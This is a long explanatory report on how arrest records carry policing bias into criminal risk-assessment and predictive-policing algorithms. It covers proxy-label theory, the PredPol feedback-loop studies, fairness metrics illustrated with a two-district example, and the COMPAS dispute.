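Even if purchasing patterns explained the whole gap, arrests would be a poor guide to conduct. Buying marijuana outdoors is no more serious than buying it in a living room, but a passing officer can see the outdoor purchase. People without private space will therefore tend to have longer arrest records for the same purchases.

Black people's share of marijuana possession arrests had risen to 41% by 2023. The overall drug arrest rate in 2024 was roughly half the 2019 rate, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America*. New records will therefore contain fewer drug arrests, but a tool that counts lifetime arrests will keep counting the old ones for decades.

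### Arrests for violent crime

Officers have less discretion over violent crime, so researchers who validate risk assessment instruments often treat violent arrests as the fairest available record. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often police made an arrest.

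| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, white offenders known to the police were more likely to be arrested, which is the opposite of the pattern for drugs and speeding.

Geography explains much of this. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders.

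As a rough calculation, if Memphis police arrested 26% of offenders of either race, and police everywhere else in Tennessee arrested 54%, the statewide rates would be about 40% for Black offenders and 53% for white offenders. This 13-point gap would arise even if no officer treated Black and white offenders differently. The actual gap in Tennessee was 20 points, so Memphis does not account for all of it. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures, and in most of the states, agencies with larger shares of Black offenders had lower arrest rates. Some gap usually remained within individual agencies.

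Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in these places. One is that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims. Most violence occurs between people of the same race, so neglect of Black victims would also mean fewer arrests of Black offenders. Consistent with this, arrest rates for Black and white offenders differed by at most two percentage points when victim and offender were of different races, except in robberies. The other explanation is that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The share of cases that police closed because the victim would not cooperate did not differ by race, but this is a weak test because police formally close few cases for that reason.

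Recording practices may also matter. A department that logs only incidents that lead to an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime. Some places also require an arrest whenever someone reports domestic violence.

None of this rules out bias against Black suspects. Fogliato and colleagues found that the apparent effect of an offender's race changed in size, and even direction, depending on which incidents they included, so no single estimate from their regressions is reliable. They also describe a study by Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger of crimes that Black and white people committed together. The place and victim were the same for everyone involved in each crime, but police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders.

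*Not as Simple as It Looked* (Akbas, 2024) attributes about 40% of the variation in violent arrests in Cincinnati to neighbourhood characteristics, and finds that race has no separate influence once the model includes concentrated disadvantage. The arrests may still be an inaccurate record of offending, because disadvantage may increase violence, change how the police respond to it, or both, and arrest data alone cannot separate these effects.

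The meaning of an arrest also changes over time. Weaver, Papachristos and Zanger-Tishler (2019), in *The Great Decoupling*, compared two generations of young Americans and found that arrest was much less closely linked to offending in the later one, particularly for young Black men. Their definition of offending excluded illegal drug use, so part of the change reflects drug enforcement. According to an article in Vital City, a policy journal, risk assessment instruments trained on people born in the 1980s overpredicted arrests among people born in the mid-1990s by more than 50%. The error appeared in every racial group.

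Arrest data can therefore overstate a group's drug offending while understating its violence. Adjusting for race with a single multiplier would correct one of these errors and make the other worse.

### Does criminal history stand in for race?

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that criminal history has become a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp disagree in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016). They studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to give them. Criminal history accounts for up to nine of the 18 possible points, including three for the number of prior arrests. They matched about 16,500 Black offenders with white offenders of the same age, sex and offence type, and followed everyone for at least a year.

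Black offenders scored 7.4 on average and white offenders 6.2. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference, and for 73% in the larger, unmatched sample. Most of the rest came from employment and education.

Skeem and Lowenkamp then asked whether criminal history was a proxy for race or a mediator, meaning a variable on the path from race to rearrest. They used a definition from Helena Kraemer and colleagues, under which history is a proxy only if race alone is the best predictor of the outcome. Race correlated with later arrest for violence at 0.05 and criminal history at 0.21, so history was not a proxy by this definition. In a further analysis, criminal history mediated 76% of the association between race and violent rearrest.

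This is a good argument against the claim that criminal history is merely a stand-in for race. Criminal history varies among people of the same race, and it would still predict rearrest if everyone were of one race. But the definition is much narrower than the usual one. A redlined postcode could also count as a mediator if it predicted default better than race did.

Being a mediator does not make a variable fair either. For example, two groups of 200 people might each include 100 active offenders. Every year the police arrest 60 of the offenders in one group and 30 in the other, regardless of whom they arrested the year before. An arrest in the first year then has a correlation of about 0.35 with an arrest in the second, while group membership has a correlation of only 0.18 with an arrest in the second. Arrest history would count as a mediator under Kraemer's criteria, although the groups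 offend equally and policing produces the entire difference in their arrest rates.

The disagreement is therefore about whether rearrest is a sound measure of reoffending. Skeem and Lowenkamp focus on violent arrests because they consider them "the most unbiased criterion available". They point out that about 60% of robbery victims describe a Black attacker, which is close to the proportion in arrest data, and that self-reports show similar racial differences for serious violence. Fogliato and colleagues' results partly support this view, since they give no sign that police are generally more likely to arrest Black violent offenders. Even when the national totals match, however, there can be large local errors, as in Memphis and Nashville.

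Skeem and Lowenkamp also reject the idea that biased records merely predict biased arrests. One reason they give is that criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both races. That would be reassuring if arrests measured offending equally well for both, which is the point in dispute. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods with different patrols, the scores matched rearrest rates perfectly even though the residents reoffended equally often. Another reason they give is that unemployment, drug problems and similar items improve the prediction even after the model allows for criminal history. This shows that the instrument does not depend on history alone, but it leaves open whether the history is accurate.

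Their best evidence is that similar instruments also predict offending reported by people themselves or by others. These reports do not depend on the police, so the instruments must be picking up some real differences in behaviour. To settle the question of racial bias, the self-reports would also have to show that the same score corresponds to the same amount of offending in both racial groups.

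Violent arrests are a fairly sound outcome to predict, but choosing them does not correct inputs that the police recorded unevenly. The item for prior arrests counts arrests of every kind, including drug arrests, and it showed the largest racial difference of the five history items that Skeem and Lowenkamp compared.

### Convictions and violent arrests as inputs

In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They found an extensive literature on arrest records and several ways in which biased records could bias an algorithm. But most tests of risk assessment instruments treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, and little research has tried to measure how much algorithmic bias the records cause. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed one method of doing so, which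 estimates how many offences never led to an arrest. Any such estimate needs information from outside the arrest data, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that even the best national incident data are not enough, because they omit unreported crimes and cannot be used to follow an offender from one incident to the next.

Replacing arrests with convictions would remove the kind of record that led to Earl Gregory losing his job, and would screen out many weak or mistaken arrests. But a conviction normally requires an arrest. If police arrest 60 of 100 offenders in one group and 30 of 100 in another, and courts convict half of those arrested in each, there are 30 convictions in the first group and 15 in the second, which is still a ratio of two to one. The gap narrows only if prosecutors and courts drop a larger share of the cases from the heavily policed group, and it widens if charging decisions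 or guilty pleas put that group at a further disadvantage.

Violent arrests are a safer input than drug arrests when the main worry is that officers choose whom to search, but they are still incomplete, to a degree that varies by offence and city. Murder had the highest arrest rates in Fogliato and colleagues' data, with only a small racial gap, but it made up less than 0.3% of the incidents, too few to tell most defendants apart. Simple assault was by far the most common offence, and a person who committed it in Nashville was about twice as likely to be arrested as one who did so in Memphis.

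## How do arrests and neighbourhood carry past policing into a prediction?

When a risk assessment tool uses past arrests to predict rearrest, heavy policing raises both the input and the label. Suppose two people each commit ten offences before a court assesses them and ten more afterwards. Police make an arrest for one offence in five where the first person lives, and for one in ten where the second lives. The first person will have two past arrests on average and an 89% chance of at least one rearrest. The second will have one past arrest on average and a 65% chance of at least one rearrest. A model that counts past arrests will rank the first person as higher risk, and the rearrest records will seem to confirm that ranking.

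The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that racial disparity in prediction depends mainly on which event a tool predicts. Most tools predict whether a person will be arrested for any offence. An accurate forecast will therefore reproduce the racial gap in arrest rates, and Mayson doubts that removing inputs can eliminate this gap from the predictions without making the tool less useful.

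That is right if the tool is meant to predict arrests. If it is meant to predict offending, removing an input can make it more accurate, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

### Equal arrest records, unequal offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues start with a simplified causal diagram of five variables. Z is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood. B0 and B1 are the person's criminal behaviour in an earlier and a later period, and A0 and A1 are the person's arrests in those periods. An analyst can observe Z, A0 and A1, but not behaviour. The arrows in the diagram correspond to four equations:

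B0 = βZ + noise

B1 = βZ + noise

A0 = αZ + γB0 + noise

A1 = αZ + γB1 + noise

Here α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, β is the link between neighbourhood and behaviour, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests. δ measures how strongly the noise in B0 and B1 moves together, since people who offend more than their neighbours in one period tend to do so in the next. No arrow runs from A0 to A1, so past arrests predict later ones only because both result from the same policing and similar behaviour.

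Suppose two people have four past arrests each, and police make an arrest for 40% of offences in one person's neighbourhood and 20% in the other's. Four arrests then suggest about ten offences in the heavily policed neighbourhood and about twenty in the other. If the average is 15 in both places, and people tend to move halfway back to the average over time, the first person will commit about 12.5 offences in the next period and the second about 17.5. At the same arrest rates, the first person will be arrested more often despite committing fewer offences, with about five arrests compared with 3.5 for the second.

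Statisticians call past arrests a collider, meaning a variable with two causes, in this case policing and offending. Among people with the same number of arrests, those who were policed more heavily tend to have offended less.

In their simulation, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β. They compared a model that predicts later arrests from past arrests alone with one that also uses neighbourhood. When β is zero, neighbourhood does not affect behaviour, and the formulas in the appendix to their 2023 preprint give the following weights.

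| | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood policing |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller model, trained on later arrests | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Best prediction of later behaviour | 0.19 | −0.08 |

The fuller model, which includes neighbourhood, raises the scores of people in heavily policed neighbourhoods when it should lower them slightly. Its typical error in predicting behaviour (the root mean squared error) is 1.07, compared with 0.99 for the simpler model without neighbourhood and 1.00 for predicting the average for everyone. The fuller model predicts arrests better, with an error of 0.91 compared with 0.97 for the simpler one. An analyst who could check the models only against arrests would therefore choose the fuller model, even though it predicts behaviour less accurately.

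### When leaving out an input helps

The theorem covers any true outcome Y, any proxy label Y′, a set of inputs X that the analyst will keep, and a further input Z that the analyst might add. Both models predict Y′ as well as their inputs allow. The theorem compares their average squared errors on Y:

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C

G is how much adding Z improves predictions of the proxy label. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same X. G can't be negative, so if C is zero or negative, adding Z never helps, and it does harm whenever it changes the predictions.

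A simpler test applies if Z is a single variable and the fuller model gives it one fixed weight. The analyst should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z correlates with the true outcome and the proxy label in opposite directions. In the example with β at zero, among people with the same arrest record, those who live in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be rearrested but less likely to offend, so the analyst should leave neighbourhood out.

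Leaving Z out gives a better prediction whenever its covariances with the true outcome and the proxy label have opposite signs, but it can also do so when the signs match. Rearranging the formula for this simpler case shows that Z improves the prediction only if the signs match and its covariance with the true outcome is more than half as large as its covariance with the proxy label. In the simulated example, the signs differ only while β is below about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out remains better until β reaches about 0.37. Including neighbourhood therefore improves the prediction only when its link to behaviour is almost as strong as the direct effect of policing on arrests, which is 0.4.

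This reasoning applies only if errors in the label vary with the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if police missed offences at random, the usual advice to include all available information would hold.

Among people with the same record, analysts can use arrest data to measure how neighbourhood correlates with rearrest, but not how it correlates with reoffending.

### Felony arrests with simulated reoffending

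Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem in their first case study, which used 25,918 cases of people whom police in a large US county had arrested for a felony between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also knew whether the arrest had happened in a "high policing" district. The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the reoffending. They gave each person log-odds of reoffending equal to

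−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 in a high-policing district and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ is an assumption about how location relates to offending among people of the same age with the same record. It makes a large difference. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending outside the high-policing districts. Inside them, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

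The model without location was better at telling reoffenders from others when ρ was negative, while the model with location was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The case study therefore shows how the choice between models depends on ρ, but not what ρ is in that county. The researchers set the effects of age and past arrests to match a regression on rearrest, so the simulation tests only errors connected with location.

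The uncertainty is greater because a "high-policing" district meant one with a disproportionately high number of arrests, which could have many officers, many offences or both. Only heavier enforcement of the same offences gives a reason to expect a negative ρ. For violent crime, arrest data can also make scores too low. Memphis police made arrests in a much smaller share of assaults than Nashville police did, so a model trained on arrests would tend to underestimate violence by Memphis residents.

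Dropping neighbourhood also leaves some of the effect of policing in place, because past arrests still reflect policing. In the simulated example with β at zero, extra policing should not change the average prediction. One standard deviation of extra policing raises it by 0.40 in the model with neighbourhood and by 0.09 in the model without.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard therefore propose keeping neighbourhood and modelling the errors in the arrest data (*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, 2024). Their model treats offending as unobserved, specifies how offending and policing together produce arrests, and infers offending from the arrests. On the same simulated example, it performed better than both earlier models at every value of β and nearly as well as a model trained on the behaviour itself.

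For this result, Mikhaeil and colleagues supplied starting estimates of β and γ centred on the true values, which a real analyst could not get from arrest data alone. When they supplied a wrong value of β, the errors again varied with neighbourhood. They accept that any prediction of crime from arrests depends on prior assumptions about crime, and recommend testing how much the predictions change under different assumptions. Mayson goes further, arguing that if nobody can make the data reliably reflect the underlying crime, they should not serve as a basis for risk assessment at all.

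### Health spending in place of need

Medical records sometimes let researchers check the true outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients with complex needs for extra-care programmes. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm therefore predicted costs for Black patients that were too low for their level of illness.

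Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it concerns a real algorithm and recorded illness. The mechanism is the same as with arrests, but too little recorded spending leads to a lack of care, rather than the unwarranted restrictions that result from too many recorded arrests.

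For their second case study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic copy of these data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. The copy approximately preserves the statistical relationships in the original records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost. The fuller model had 150 inputs, including past spending, race, sex and age. The simpler one had only the 128 inputs that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

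The simpler model enrolled more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size. Both models used the same flawed label, so the gain came entirely from leaving out inputs. The researchers removed spending and demographic data together, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the 22 omitted inputs had made the other model worse.

A diagnosis is also a proxy for disease, since a patient usually has to see a doctor to get one. Mikhaeil and colleagues cite an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. They tested their method on a national health survey that measures blood sugar and so identifies diabetes even in people without a diagnosis. Adding insurance status to models trained on diagnoses made them worse at predicting actual diabetes. A model that corrected for the difference using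 published rates of undiagnosed diabetes came close to one trained on true disease status.

The method worked here because outside research had measured how often the label was wrong for each group. Researchers can do something similar for a few kinds of conduct, such as speeding, but courts have no comparable measurement for most offences.

### How much unequal arrest rates shift real scores

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) is the closest attempt at such a measurement for existing risk assessment instruments. The researchers drew 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012, and calculated four scores for each person. Two scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool that separately scores the risk of any new arrest and of a new violent arrest. The other two come from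 Virginia's pretrial instrument and OGRS3, a British reconviction scale. None of the four scores uses race as an input.

In a first comparison, Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence received similar scores, as one would expect from tools that mostly count past cases.

Zilka and colleagues then estimated the offences that had not led to an arrest. They used national surveys of drug users and crime victims to get arrest rates by race, sex, age and offence, and divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offences. For example, 20 drug arrests at an arrest rate of 2% imply 1,000 drug offences, 980 of them without an arrest. They distributed the missing offences at random within each group, giving more to people who already had arrests for the same offence. Finally, they matched people again,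 this time on total offences.

| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on partly simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The figures are percentages of each score's full range. The Public Safety Assessment's score for any new arrest runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% is 0.36 of a point. A gap of that size would arise if about one in three Black defendants scored a point higher than white defendants with the same offending and the rest scored the same. Whether this changes a decision depends on where the court sets its thresholds.

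The gap grows because a Black person and a white person with the same number of offences tend to have different numbers of arrests, and the instruments count the arrests. An audit that matches people on arrests removes this difference before it compares them, so it can't find the bias.

The scores and arrest records are real, but the extra offences are simulated, and the size of the gap between Black and white people depends on them. The main analysis attributed all of each group's estimated offences to people who already had an arrest record, which is certainly too many. The gap remained when Zilka and colleagues cut that share to 30%, and when they changed how strongly the extra offences followed past arrests. When they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gap in the score for any new arrest doubled to 14.2%.

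A more serious weakness is that the researchers applied national arrest rates to a single county, when rates differ considerably even between two cities in Tennessee. The results for Hispanic people are also unreliable. The gap between Hispanic and white people did not grow in the main analysis, but the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used white people's rates.

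### Feedback in predictive policing

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed pattern of policing. If police use predictions to decide where to patrol, the predictions also influence the next round of data. Researchers have studied this mostly through PredPol, a program that several US police forces used in the 2010s to choose daily patrol areas. PredPol adapted a model of earthquakes. Each small area has a baseline crime rate, and every recorded crime raises the predicted rate there by an amount that fades over time, like the risk of aftershocks. The program used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

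In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

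Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black people at roughly twice the rate for white people, although estimated drug use was about equal. This disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. To add feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted areas and elsewhere then kept growing.

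No police force had acted on these predictions. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it left drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair reason not to treat Oakland as a test of the product in use. But PredPol's reply also supports the main point, that the choice of crime data determines whether the predictions reflect crime or enforcement.

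*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically as an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the system's estimate of area A's share of crime.

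Police find crime only where they go, and the more crime they record in an area, the more often they are sent back. This can be modelled as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. A ball is drawn at random and put back, police visit the area it stands for, and if they find crime there, another ball of that colour is added. If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols need not settle at an even split. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

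"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Starting from equal counts and ignoring chance, B would have twice as many balls as A only after A's count had grown about a thousandfold. The risk arises sooner when the rates differ more. In a simulation with Oakland data, where old records gradually dropped out, the urn model came to assign every patrol to the area with the most recorded drug crime. Splitting patrols between that area and the next busiest one by estimated drug use would have given it 57%.

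Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54% of patrols in the example of 10% and 11%, close to the correct 52%. For the busiest Oakland area and a randomly chosen one, it gives the busiest area 66%, when the correct share is 61%. These errors are modest, but the calculation is based on the assumption that residents' reports match the true crime rates in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven.

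They also proposed a correction. If police spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the system should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, this leaves the same number of records from each area. With this correction, the urn in their simulations settled on the right split, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it. The correction removes the effect of where officers go, but not the effect of what they do there, such as whom they stop.

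### A trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses observed arrests from a randomised trial. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm of the kind PredPol sold chose the boxes on some days, and a police analyst chose them on others. The maps were assigned at random, and officers did not know which kind they had received.

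The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on days when the algorithm chose the boxes, but officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on those days. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar under both methods in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

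This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial composition of arrests much worse than the analysts' maps did, but it does not show that either method was fair, since both could have sent officers disproportionately to the same communities. The Markup (2021) noted that PredPol's founders ran the study. Brantingham and colleagues say they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

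The trial was also a poor test for feedback. The two methods alternated within the same divisions, so crimes that officers recorded on the algorithm's days could also inform the analysts' maps, and a loop might not show up as a difference between the methods. The algorithm also predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using crimes that police mostly learn about from victims. Ensign and colleagues would expect a weaker loop under those conditions. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system relies on arrests or on offences that police enforce at their discretion.

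Patrol locations can affect later risk scores even when the patrol software has no feedback loop. An arrest in an area the software flagged goes on a person's record, and a court's risk assessment tool may count it years later without any information about why an officer was there.

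## Which statistical fairness measures reveal proxy bias?

Auditors usually test a scoring system by comparing its decisions, errors or scores between groups. Several of these comparisons require data on what people did afterwards. In criminal justice, arrests are often the only record of this, so the audit can contain the same error as the model. Real data cannot show how far this misleads an auditor because people's true behaviour is unknown, but an invented example can specify that behaviour.

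### Two districts with the same behaviour

Two hypothetical districts, H and L, each have 1,000 residents. In each district, 400 people have offended before, and 200 of them will offend again. Of the other 600, 60 will offend for the first time. Police arrest 80% of offenders in H and 40% in L, and never arrest an innocent person. Everyone in H belongs to one racial group and everyone in L to another. For simplicity, any later offence counts as reoffending and any later arrest counts as rearrest.

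Police have arrested 320 people in district H and 160 in district L. A model that predicts rearrest from arrest record and district will give residents with each combination of the two the following score.

| Residents | Number | Score (predicted rearrest) | Share who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, with a record | 320 | 40% | 50% |
| L, with a record | 160 | 20% | 50% |
| H, no record | 680 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
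| L, no record | 840 | 8.6% | 21.4% |

All the scores are too low because police miss some offences, but the error is much larger in L. Among people without a record, the model gives L's residents lower scores than other residents even though they are riskier, because more of L's past offenders escaped arrest.

Suppose a court flags everyone with a record as high risk, which is what any threshold between about 12% and 20% would do.

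### Comparing decisions

Demographic parity requires the court to flag the same share of each group. If D = 1 means a flag and A is the group, the formula is

P(D = 1 | A = H) = P(D = 1 | A = L)

where the vertical bar means "among". The court flags 32% of people in H and 16% in L, so the system fails. The formula contains no outcome, so errors in the later arrests cannot distort the result. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, tested common measures on 14 benchmark data sets under several kinds of data error and found demographic parity the most robust.

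But a gap in flag rates can have many causes. If police worked equally hard in both districts but H had twice as many past offenders, the flag rates could be the same as in this example.

The court could also achieve parity without helping anyone in H. If it flagged another 160 of L's residents without records, chosen at random, it would flag 32% of each district. About 126 of those 160 would never have reoffended. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a less obvious case, in which a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the overall rates.

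The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, tolerates some difference. It compares the rates at which groups receive the favourable outcome, in this case a low-risk rating:

lower favourable rate ÷ higher favourable rate ≥ 0.8

The share of people not flagged is 68% in H and 84% in L. The ratio of these rates is 0.81, so the system passes the four-fifths rule, even though people in H are twice as likely to be flagged. An auditor who compared the flag rates instead, 16% in L and 32% in H, would get a ratio of 0.5. The four-fifths rule is a weak test whenever most people receive the favourable outcome.

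Ferrara also objects that a fixed cut-off ignores sample size. With 1,000 people in each district, chance could hardly produce a gap of 16 percentage points, yet such a gap passes the rule. In a small group, the rule can flag a difference that is due to chance. If an employer hires 30% of applicants from every group in the long run, a group of 20 applicants will still fall below four-fifths of that rate about 24% of the time.

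Conditional parity compares only people who are alike on some legitimate factor, W:

P(D = 1 | W = w, A = H) = P(D = 1 | W = w, A = L), for every value w

This makes sense when the factor is sound. For example, a ranking may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a level of education that the job requires. But the two-district system passes perfectly if W is the arrest record, because the court flags every record holder and nobody else. It fails badly if W is past offending, because the court flags 80% of past offenders in H and 40% in L. An auditor has data on arrests but not on offending, and so will usually run the version that the system passes. Zilka and colleagues found the same problem in Texas, where matching people on arrests hid most of the gap between Black and white defendants.

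### Comparing errors and scores

Other measures bring in an outcome, Y, which equals 1 if the event happens. Error-rate balance has two parts. Groups must have equal false positive rates, the share of people without the outcome whom the court flags, and equal false negative rates, the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = H) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = L)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = H) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = L)

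Predictive parity reverses the first condition and asks whether a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = H) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = L)

Calibration concerns the score, S, before anyone sets a threshold. In its strict form, people with a score of s have the outcome at a rate of s, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = s

An auditor with only arrest data has to use rearrest as Y. The next table compares that audit with one that uses reoffending.

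| | H, by rearrest | L, by rearrest | H, by reoffending | L, by reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 24.2% | 14.3% | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| False negative rate | 38.5% | 69.2% | 38.5% | 69.2% |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Average score | 20.8% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 10.4% |
| Actual rate of the outcome | 20.8% | 10.4% | 26% | 26% |

The error rates reveal a problem with either label. People in H who will never reoffend are twice as likely to be flagged as such people in L. In the arrest data this ratio is smaller, about 1.7, because flagged reoffenders who were not arrested count as false positives, and L has more of them. The false negative rates in the arrest data are correct only because police in each district catch a random share of reoffenders. If police caught mainly people with records, these rates would be wrong.

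Predictive parity is misleading here. Half of the flagged people in each district reoffend, but the share who are rearrested is half as large in L as in H. An auditor who used rearrest to check the flags would therefore wrongly conclude that the court is too hard on L.

The scores are perfectly calibrated to rearrest, although they understate reoffending much more in L than in H. Testing for this calibration also gives the developer a reason to use district. A model that used only the record would give every record holder a score of 33.3%. Half of the record holders in each district reoffend, but police rearrest 40% of record holders in H and 20% in L. The simpler model would therefore fail a test of calibration to rearrest in each district, and the developer could make it pass by adding district.

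The district variable matters more at other thresholds. If the court raised its threshold to 30%, it would flag only H's record holders and nobody in L, despite the identical reoffending rates. The favourable-outcome ratio would fall to 0.68 and fail the four-fifths rule. Calibration would not change, because its formula does not include the threshold.

Even a perfect label would remove only part of the problem. A model trained on actual reoffending would give people with records in both districts a score of 50%, and a 30% threshold would flag exactly those people. The false positive rates would still be 21.6% in H and 10.8% in the other district, because the police recorded more of H's past offenders. Checking calibration against the true outcome would not reveal this gap, which comes from the records used as input.

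An auditor might also change the recorded race and check whether the score moves. Nothing happens, since race is not an input.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about these measures began in May 2016, when ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of COMPAS. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. To calculate error rates, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk and checked whether each of 7,214 defendants was arrested again within two years.

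| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings followed by rearrest | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, pointed to the fourth row. A higher-risk rating was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, so the tool came close to predictive parity.

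Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS on grounds of calibration. Police rearrested 35% of low-risk Black defendants and 29% of low-risk white defendants. The figures were 56% and 53% at medium risk, and 75% and 73% at high risk. Once their regression included the score, age and sex, adding race did not significantly improve the prediction. They also objected that ProPublica had split a ten-point scale into two categories and tested COMPAS on pretrial defendants, although its developers designed it for people on probation.

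In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found large differences in error rates between Black and white defendants across the range of cut-offs, including the higher one that critics preferred. The choice of cut-off therefore does not explain the gap. Among defendants without a rearrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, charge and number of prior offences.

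ProPublica mistakenly kept some people in its data who had been rearrested but whose two-year follow-up was incomplete. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the share of ratings that are right, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

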